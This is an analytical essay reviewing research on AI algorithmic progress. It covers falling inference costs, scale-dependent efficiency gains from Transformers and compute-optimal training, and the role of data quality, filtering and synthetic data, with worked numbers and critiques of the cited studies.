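Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measure this benefit directly. They recovered old prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and kept the lowest price on offer for each model. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests gives the cost of running a whole benchmark. They then estimated how fast that cost fell for a given score:

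log(cost) = constant + a × log-odds of score + b × time

Their main results use only models that, when they came out, no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, has the most data. Suppose it costs $1.00 to run the test and reach a given score.

1. A year later, the same score costs 19 cents, a 5.3-fold fall.
2. Among open-weight models alone, it costs 22 cents, a 4.6-fold fall. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep profit margins small. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 1.15 to shrinking margins on closed models.
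3. Cheaper hardware alone would have lowered the cost to 70 cents. Better methods must account for the rest of the fall, from 70 cents to 22, which is a factor of 3.2.

The third step contains an error. Epoch's long-run figure is a 30% annual increase in computation per dollar, which makes a given computation 23% cheaper each year, not 30%. Dividing by 1.3 instead of 1.43 gives 3.5× a year. The correction is small compared with the original estimate's 90% confidence interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

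The second step is weaker. On a set of competition maths problems, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year for all models and 4.7-fold for open-weight ones, which would mean margins shrank by a factor of 2.5 a year. Companies charge the same price per token whatever the question, so margins can hardly have shrunk so much more on maths than on science. Closed models may have improved faster at maths. The estimate for better methods is still similar, at 3.3× a year, because it uses only the open-weight figure.

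The choice of models affects the estimate more than either correction. When all the open-weight models are included, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than would be expected from cheaper hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for speed or for abilities the test doesn't measure. That is plausible, but their main sample also makes the decline look faster, because it excludes new models that are both worse and more expensive than an older one. The 3× a year figure therefore describes the best-value models on the market rather than typical new ones.

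Prices also fell much faster for high GPQA scores than for low ones, by 31-fold a year in the top range and only 1.7-fold in the bottom range. Epoch AI found faster declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, with 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. But Epoch tracked the price per token, and newer models often generate many more tokens per answer. Gundlach and colleagues also cover a later period and more models.

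### Cheaper to run is not cheaper to train

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes about 2 × N per token. A developer can therefore reduce the compute needed to run a model without reducing the compute needed to train it. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and one with 50 billion trained on 4 trillion both need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If they perform equally well, the smaller one takes half as much compute to run, with no gain in training efficiency.

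OpenAI seems to have made this kind of trade after GPT-4. Interconnects puts GPT-4 at about 200 billion active parameters and cites rumours of as few as 60 billion for its successor, GPT-4o. Yet Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4o used nearly twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

Reasoning models make the opposite trade, reaching higher scores for the same training compute but using more compute on every answer. On GPQA, Gundlach and colleagues find that scores improved by 1.30 a year in log-odds among the best-value models, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held constant. About half of the progress was therefore associated with higher spending per test. The effect was smaller for maths and coding. Researchers who accounted only for training compute would attribute all of this progress to better software.

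The relevant kind of efficiency depends on the question. Tadepalli's model of AI-driven research is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, so the right measure is how efficiently models run. Training efficiency is the right measure for estimating how much compute the next frontier model will need.

### Similar rates with different causes

Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 3× a year and Dario Amodei's guess of 4× concern training, while the price-based 3× concerns running models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that these figures are "three totally different stories" rather than confirmations of one another.

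Byrnes accepts the price-based rate but thinks distillation explains most of it. When developers train small models on the outputs of large ones, every improvement in the large models also improves the small ones. Ever smaller models can then reach a given score, even if the distillation method never changes. If so, part of the fall in prices depends on developers continuing to spend more on their largest models. Byrnes doesn't estimate how large that part is.

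The objection to Amodei's figure is double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and slower communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Amodei might count this 1.5-fold improvement as algorithmic progress. But an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already counted the full value of the new chips, so multiplying the two growth rates would count the engineers' work twice. Byrnes also finds 4× a year implausible over a long period, since it would compound to 16,000× in seven years. But Amodei offered it only as a guess about the current rate, and thought progress had been slower before.

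Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or 2.5× a year, in line with the usual rate. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, engineering optimisations 2.5× and better data 8×. Byrnes chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to show that such a split is possible, and other splits would fit the total equally well.

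## Efficiency gains that grow with the size of the training run

Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, which seems to contradict the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for 2014 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers a way to reconcile the two. Hans Gundlach, who also led *The Price of Progress*, and six colleagues argue that most of the gain came from two changes that save little compute in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. If they are right, developers got much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress by training larger models with methods they already had.

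The first version of the paper, from November 2025, accounted for a total gain of 21,400×, a figure that still appears in commentary. The November 2026 version accounts for 3,360×. The figures below come from the later version unless otherwise noted.

### The gain as a function of compute

Earlier estimates give each innovation a single compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach's team instead defines the gain as a function of compute. If a model trained with an old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with a new method and compute C / f(C), the new method's gain at that scale is f(C).

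If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the new method shifts the line on the graph of capability against compute to the left, parallel to the old one. If f(C) rises with C, the new line is steeper. f(C) may be undefined at some scales, because an old method that has stopped improving can't match the new one with any amount of compute.

### What small models can account for

Gundlach's team began with ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 400 times smaller than GPT-2. They undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a prediction error of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

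| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler normalisation formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

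These gains do not multiply. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the team's direct comparison found 7.9 times less. The team also built a "retro" Transformer with four components close to those of the 2017 original. The separate estimates predict a 3.55× gain from modernising it, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

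A likely reason is that the parts of a modern Transformer work best together, so putting back one old part does more harm than that part did in its original setting, and an ablation overstates the new part's contribution. The exact shortfall is uncertain. The 7.9× and 1.33× come from curves fitted to many model sizes, but individual training runs give 5.9× and 2.7×, so the four newer components may overlap much less than the fitted curves suggest.

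Mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) are hard to test on small models. Drawing on other studies, the team estimates that they improve efficiency by about 2×, 3× and 1.6× respectively. Multiplying these gains by the 7.9× from the experiments gives a total of 76×, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000×.

Ablations also miss some of the value of these methods. Several save little compute but make training more stable, and a method that keeps a large run from failing can matter more than you would expect from its compute-equivalent gain. For example, the team found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent in batches of more than 128 examples.

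### Why Transformers pull ahead at larger scales

To look for gains that grow, Gundlach's team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. The team then fitted a scaling law to the best result at each level of compute:

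L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

L is the prediction error, and 1.9 is the part no model could avoid. Each architecture has its own constants, A and a. The larger a is, the faster the avoidable error falls as compute grows.

| Architecture | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The retro Transformer improves almost as fast as the modern one, so most of the change in slope came with the architecture itself. To find the gain at a given scale, set the avoidable errors of the LSTM and the modern Transformer equal:

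39.7 × C_LSTM^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Here C is the Transformer's compute and C_LSTM is the compute an LSTM needs to match it. The ratio C_LSTM / C grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM compute needed to match it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
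| 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ | about 40× |
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²² | about 500× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3,360× |

The last row is the team's own total, and the other rows follow from the fitted constants. A single figure for the Transformer is hard to interpret because the gain grows with the size of the training run. If these curves are right, Ho and colleagues' estimates of 7× to 10× apply to very small runs.

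### Balancing model size against data

The other change that matters more at scale is how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at more similar rates. Gundlach's team uses a formula from that study in which parameters grow as C^0.45 and tokens as C^0.55.

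The difference is large even for a medium-sized run. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives a model with about 6 billion parameters trained on 370 billion tokens.

The team calculated, without training any models, the error each balance would produce under the Chinchilla scaling law, then the compute the better balance would need to match the worse one. According to their formula, the two rules perform almost equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain from switching is 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP, because Kaplan's rule moves further from the best balance as training compute grows. Ho and colleagues' published estimate of 1.25× to 1.6× for the same switch matches the formula's results for runs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP.

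### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach's team takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as the compute budget for 2023 and multiplies the gains at that scale.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's balance | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Newer Transformer components | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The team's retro Transformers already had plenty of training data for their size, and their fitted curve implies a gain of 1,309× over LSTMs. The 352× gain, for a Transformer with Kaplan's balance between model size and training data, was calculated by dividing that figure by 3.7, not measured separately. An error in the 3.7× would therefore change the split between the first two rows but not the total.

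The 2.6× gain, which the team calls scale-invariant, is only roughly constant across scales. The same components gained 1.33× in the small models. The gain is larger at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP because the modern Transformer's exponent is slightly larger than the retro one's (0.093 against 0.089), and this difference adds up over many orders of magnitude.

The first two changes make up 88% of the log gain, but only 45% of the log gain required training runs above 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the fitted curves, a modern Transformer already has an advantage of about 90× over an LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which in logarithms is 55% of the 3,360×.

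The total gain also depends on the size of the training run. The same curves would give a gain of roughly 60,000× at the scale of GPT-4, which used about 1,600 times as much compute as the budget in this calculation. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that algorithmic progress may have amounted to only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in a decade.

A gain of 3,360× over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 works out to 2.1× a year, and the 76× gain for small models works out to about 1.5× a year. Cunningham and colleagues use annual rates of 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier when they review the evidence on self-improving AI. The latest version of the paper lowers the frontier rate to about 2.1×.

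The 22,000× estimate is still 6.5 times as large as the 3,360×. The fitted curves reproduce the 3,360× without mixture-of-experts, better data or better tokenisers, so that figure seems to exclude them. The team's estimates for these improvements multiply to 9.6×, more than enough to close the gap if they hold at this scale and don't overlap. But closing the gap would not confirm much, because the interval around the 22,000× is so wide.

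The changes between versions are a better guide to how reliable the total is. The abstract in the paper's listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives 6,930×. That is about twice the latest figure, as expected if it included the 2× gain from mixture-of-experts. The first version's 21,400× was for a larger training run, of about 10²³ FLOP, which explains a factor of a little over two of the difference. In every version, scale-dependent changes accounted for close to 90% of the log gain.

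### The same models, improving by 63% or not at all

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach's team illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods but get more compute every year. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays flat relative to dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. It stays flat because the team assumes that mixture-of-experts saves a constant 2× over dense Transformers.

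Suppose the gain over an LSTM is 1,000× in the first year.

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000× | 2× |
| 2 | 1,630× | 2× |
| 3 | 2,657× | 2× |
| 4 | 4,331× | 2× |

The figures in the middle column rise even though nobody invents anything in this example, because an LSTM would fall further behind with every increase in compute. Given the fitted exponents, a 63% annual rise in the gain over an LSTM corresponds to compute growing about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the gain would rise by about 80% a year.

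Both columns are correct, but they apply to different questions. The middle one is useful to a historian asking how much the switch from LSTMs was worth, but not to a developer who already trains Transformers.

The right-hand column is flat only if the gain from mixture-of-experts does not grow with compute, and that assumption is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which the gain does grow. One estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain grows with compute, the models in the table would show some progress against dense Transformers too, even with no new inventions.

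### Credit that belongs to compute and methods together

A log share, such as the Google DeepMind estimate of 45% for algorithms, requires an efficiency gain that does not depend on compute. When the gain grows with compute, part of it exists only because both algorithms and compute changed.

A new training method might make a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP perform as well as an old-method run with 10 times the compute, and a run of 10²² FLOP perform as well as an old-method run with 100 times the compute. If a developer moves from the old method at 10¹⁸ FLOP to the new one at 10²² FLOP, effective compute, measured as the equivalent under the old method, rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP, or by six orders of magnitude.

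| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first, then the method | 4 orders (67%) | 2 orders (33%) |
| Method first, then compute | 5 orders (83%) | 1 order (17%) |

Compute alone accounts for four of the six orders of magnitude, and the method alone accounts for one. The remaining one appears only when the developer has both. A Shapley decomposition would divide that one equally and give compute 75% of the total, but the equal division is a convention for sharing credit that no experiment could confirm.

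If the lines are parallel, the method adds the same number of orders of magnitude at any scale, so the log shares are unique. The formulas that Ho and colleagues used assume parallel lines, so they can assign the joint part to software even when they fit the data well.

Better methods also benefit developers less equally than the usual picture of software progress suggests, because a competitor with a thousandth of the budget can copy a method but gains less from it. By the same reasoning, Forethought argues that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI capabilities for longer than forecasts suggest when they assume that efficiency triples every year.

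### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The weakest part of the argument is how far it extrapolates from the experiments. The largest models in the scaling runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the Transformer trend line has to extend by more than five orders of magnitude to reach 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The LSTM trend line has to extend by more than eight, because an LSTM would need 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that Transformer. That is about twice the compute used to train GPT-4, and nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale.

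The effect of small errors in the exponents grows over such distances. Gundlach's team tested this by raising and lowering the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25%.

| What stays fixed when the exponent changes | Total gain |
|---|---|
| The LSTM's measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 485× to 35,860× |
| The constant A | 17× to 2.16 million× |

The range in the first row is more reasonable, because changing the exponent while A stays fixed also changes the predicted errors of the small LSTMs, which the team measured. The narrower range equals 1.8× to 2.6× a year over eleven years. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the log gain in every case.

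The fits are tight, with a margin of only 0.001 on the LSTM exponent, and the team worries more about tuning. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs could make their line steeper and the Transformer's advantage smaller. The team did try two obvious changes, adding a second LSTM layer and using the dropout settings that earlier researchers had recommended, but both made the results worse.

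The exponents themselves also vary between studies. The modern Transformer's 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 found by a careful earlier replication, but the original Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different data and a different tokeniser. The team measured both exponents on a single dataset, with passages of just 128 tokens, and the LSTM exponent might change by a similar amount with other data. Such changes would matter even if the difference between the exponents stayed the same, because how fast the gain grows depends on their ratio. With exponents of 0.154 and 0.128, for example, the gain would grow only as about C^0.20 instead of C^0.39.

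Old translation models allow a rough check at a scale beyond the experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares the compute figures in the original Transformer paper. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a system that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23×. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did about as well as a system that used 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52×. At those two scales, the fitted curves for the retro Transformer give gains of about 90× and 175× over an LSTM.

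The curves therefore predict gains three to four times larger than these comparisons show. Some difference is expected, because the older systems were not plain LSTMs and translation is a different task. But the check provides no evidence that the extrapolation underestimates the gains.

Epoch AI's Anson Ho, writing about the study's first version, thinks the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence. He notes that the study has no experiments on training data or post-training. The effects would be easier to judge with the same comparison at larger scales, but Gundlach told Ho that a shortage of compute had kept the experiments small.

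Ho also doubts that scale dependence can explain recent progress, since capabilities kept improving during a year in which training compute hardly grew. He thinks better data is more likely the cause. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is an especially poor explanation for the efficiency gains of 6× to 16× a year estimated for models released since 2023, because nearly all of those models are Transformers. It explains the gains up to 2023 much better.

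### Whether developers found these methods because they were scaling

Sanderson's team at the University of Chicago had already proposed a similar distinction. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at small and large scales, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears only at large ones. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency by 20× to 50× and mixture-of-experts by 7× to 11×, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed each improved efficiency by less than 2×.

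The experiments tested five methods on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less compute-efficient.

| Method | Class | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
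| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

These results are weak evidence for the classes that Sanderson and colleagues take them to support. The larger model used only about twice as much compute as the smaller one. In the larger model, the two compute-dependent methods were less harmful but still did not help. The combined gain from the supposedly independent methods fell by almost half, so by these measurements it also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. The published errors also conflict with the published gains. In the larger model, both compute-dependent methods reached a lower error than the baseline, which by the paper's definition means a gain of at least 1.

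Multi-query attention is also an odd test case because it is designed to save memory when a model generates text. In its original tests, it made generation 12 times faster but left training speed almost unchanged. FlashAttention raises a similar problem. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by moving data around the chip more efficiently, but its compute-equivalent gain is about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

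Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. This is a stronger claim than saying that their benefits grow with scale, because a researcher could discover such a method in a small experiment, notice that its advantage increases with model size, and predict that it will be valuable in a large run.

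On the online forum LessWrong, where Josephson reposted the essay, one commenter objected that the original experiments on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all used around 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, roughly seven orders of magnitude below today's frontier runs. An H100 running at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in about seven hours. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from experiments that used a thousandth of its compute.

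The history of these three methods supports the objection, but they are unusually large advances, which would be easier to spot in small experiments. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. In reply to a similar objection, Josephson says that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more compute than most researchers had a few years ago.

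Scaling may also have influenced which methods researchers looked for and kept. Forethought describes a pool of possible improvements that changes as compute grows. An idea that beats a well-tuned older method by 10% in a small run is easy to miss, but if its advantage is tenfold in a large run, researchers will notice it even with a clumsy implementation. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, a bad first version might still have beaten LSTMs by a factor of 100.

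This complicates any estimate of what would have happened without scaling. Using the first version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency would have risen only 155-fold between 2017 and 2025, instead of 21,400-fold, if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of 7. But Forethought evaluated the methods that researchers found while compute was growing. Researchers stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had good reason to look for methods that work best at that scale, and might have found some that nobody looked for while compute was growing. They might also have made fewer discoveries, because they would have had less compute for experiments and could not have used large runs to learn which ideas scale.

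## Data quality, synthetic data and distillation

The experiments that compared LSTMs with Transformers used the same training text for both, so they could not measure gains from better data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that these gains make up most of software progress. Whether he is right matters for forecasts, because there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text.

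### More data and better data

Training on a token takes the same amount of compute whether the token comes from a textbook or from spam. More data therefore counts as scale, while better data, from which a model learns more per token, counts as software progress.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds a category, coverage, for knowledge and skills that the existing data lacks. A dataset might contain many finished financial models but nothing on how an expert builds one. Estimates based on benchmarks do not separate coverage from quality, since both raise scores without extra compute.

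Raising data quality often reduces quantity. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text down to 3.8 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, equivalent to about four passes through the filtered set. Further repetition brings much smaller gains after roughly four passes, according to earlier research cited in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026). A longer training run needs either looser filtering or new text. This is one reason developers use synthetic data, which is text written or rewritten by a model.

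### The case that most algorithmic progress is data progress

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, instead of treating everything except compute as algorithms. Millidge, who works in the field, thinks that only a few recent algorithmic changes had much effect, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that better data had a far larger effect than most other algorithmic changes, such as new optimisers and better mixture-of-experts designs.

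The main example is Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025. Millidge considers its architecture and training setup practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. Qwen3's training data prepared it better for the tests that people care about, though Llama 2 probably still retains more information from obscure sources such as old forum posts.

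Spending on data also supports the argument. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data and expert-written examples to AI developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's training set is also bigger. Millidge admits that the essay's evidence is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes training an old and a new architecture on both old and new data, with the same compute each time, to test the claim.

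### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a larger version of that test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. UltraFineWeb's developers filtered a far larger crawl using a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

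Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied model size to find the best balance between parameters and data, and repeated the runs with at least three random seeds. They used the same tokeniser and context length in every run.

Prediction error depends on the text, so they instead compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. The table gives the compute-equivalent gains at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

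| Change, 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0× | 1.51× | 66% |
| Better model recipes | 3.7× | 1.24× | 34% |
| Product of the two | 44× | 1.87× | 100% |
| Both changes, measured together | about 15× | 1.57× | |

To test whether the gains from recipes and datasets are independent, Patel and Han trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores, and they conclude that the gains are mostly independent.

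The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. If the gains were independent, they should multiply to 44×, but moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair gained only about 15×. The additive formula can fit 49 scores fairly well even if the newest recipe adds little to the newest data. Each combination also had only one seed, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

Because the gains overlap, the shares depend on the order of counting. If all three gains are measured from the 2019 pair, data accounts for 92% of the joint log gain when counted first and 52% when counted second, for a Shapley average of 72%. At this scale, data has the larger share in either order.

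Patel and Han warn that their runs were very small. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them. Junk in the training data does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can tolerate weaker text and needs more text than strict filtering leaves. Like the earlier ablations, small runs also can't be used to measure the value of methods that keep large runs stable or make them fit on the hardware.

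Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most of the datasets are selections from the same web crawl, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data, text written by experts and new sources. The best data for a coding test would also have differed from the best data for a test of general knowledge.

Even at face value, the experiment supports only part of Millidge's claim. Data accounted for the larger part of the gain that Patel and Han measured, but that gain, 1.51× a year, is well below most estimates of software progress. On a log scale, it is less than 40% of Ho and colleagues' 3× a year and less than 20% of Ho's later guess of 10×. The rest could come from data that Patel and Han didn't test, from scale-dependent methods or from post-training, or the higher estimates could be wrong.

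### How filtering works, and how much web datasets differ

Li and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and changed only the data. They trained models with 412 million to 7 billion parameters and tested them on up to 53 tasks. Their best dataset took four steps to build:

1. Extract the text from each web page. Using a better extraction program raised the score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 20.7 to 24.1.
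2. Discard spam and broken text with simple rules.
3. Remove duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. Score the remaining documents with a classifier and keep the top 10%.

The classifier is a small program that looks at words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish random web pages from good examples, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Filtering with these examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Human judgements of quality helped little in choosing text.

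Filtering improves efficiency because less compute is used on text from which the model learns little. But the best classifier also favoured text that resembles answers to questions, and the tests consist largely of questions. This fits Millidge's description of data that developers match to the tasks they measure. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the gain. When Li and colleagues removed text that overlapped with MMLU, the model's score on that test rose from 51.8% to 52.7%.

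Older datasets differ much less from one another. With the same recipe and 7-billion-parameter models, the scores were 34.2 for C4, 35.0 for Dolma, 35.3 for RedPajama and 36.9 for RefinedWeb. In other runs with models of this size, doubling the training tokens added about 3 to 5 points, so the 2.7-point gap between the best and worst of the four is worth less than a doubling of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a looser figure, placing most older web datasets in the study within 3× of one another.

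This is the best evidence against Millidge's argument as an account of progress up to 2023. If better data contributed at most 3× to the 76× total gain that Gundlach's team estimated for small models, it accounted for at most about a quarter of the gain on a log scale.

By the same rule of thumb, matching the classifier's score of 41.0 would take roughly 2× the compute with RefinedWeb and 3× to 4× with C4. In a larger run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion filtered tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B, with a seventh of the compute. The training recipes also differed, so the data may not explain the whole gain.

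The 12× from Patel and Han and the 3× for older datasets are compatible if most of the improvement came late. In their experiment the Pile, a 2020 collection of 22 sources, did worse than OpenWebText, so datasets did not improve steadily. If most of the improvement did come late, better data would explain little of the 22,000-fold gain estimated up to 2023, but considerably more of the progress since.

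### Rewriting web text

Developers can improve filtered web text by having a model rephrase it. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes this from having a model write new text from scratch. The model might turn a page into questions and answers, a table, or a maths problem with a worked solution. The developer then trains a new model on a mix of rephrased and ordinary web text. Training on the same facts in a clearer form and more varied wording is more useful than training on the same page again.

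For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone did notably worse.

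The 5× to 10× gain excludes the compute used to rewrite the text. The 7-billion-parameter model that did the rewriting uses about 14 billion operations to generate each token, while training a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 6 billion operations per token. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic and the developer uses each only once, generating them adds nearly 80% to the compute needed to train the smaller model, which reduces the gain to about 3× to 6×. The extra compute matters less if the developer uses the rewritten text for many training runs or a much larger model.

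The web text in that study was also unfiltered, so a good filter might have achieved some of the same improvement with less compute. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared rewritten text with a stronger baseline, the filtered data from *DataComp-LM*. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

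| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Filtered web text from *DataComp-LM* | 13.77 |
| Rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |
| Rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Rewritten as lists of common questions | 14.45 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Summarised | 13.01 |

Most of the older rewriting prompts tested did no better than good web text. A larger generator didn't help much either. Maths problems from a 1-billion-parameter model gave a score of 15.31, compared with 14.76 for those from a 27-billion-parameter model. If the benefit came from a large model passing on its knowledge, the larger generator should have done better. The form of the text probably matters more than the generator's knowledge.

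### Training on generated text alone

*It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the French company Pleias and several universities, reports more success with a fully synthetic dataset called SYNTH. The researchers used 58,698 Wikipedia articles to generate nearly 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two models with the same architecture and compute trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even though those two had received extra training in answering questions.

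The comparison with Wikipedia is partly unfair because the Wikipedia model was trained on the same text about 17 times. The comparison with the PDF dataset avoids this problem, since that model was trained on most of its text only once. The SYNTH models also scored poorly on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as one would expect given their small set of source articles.

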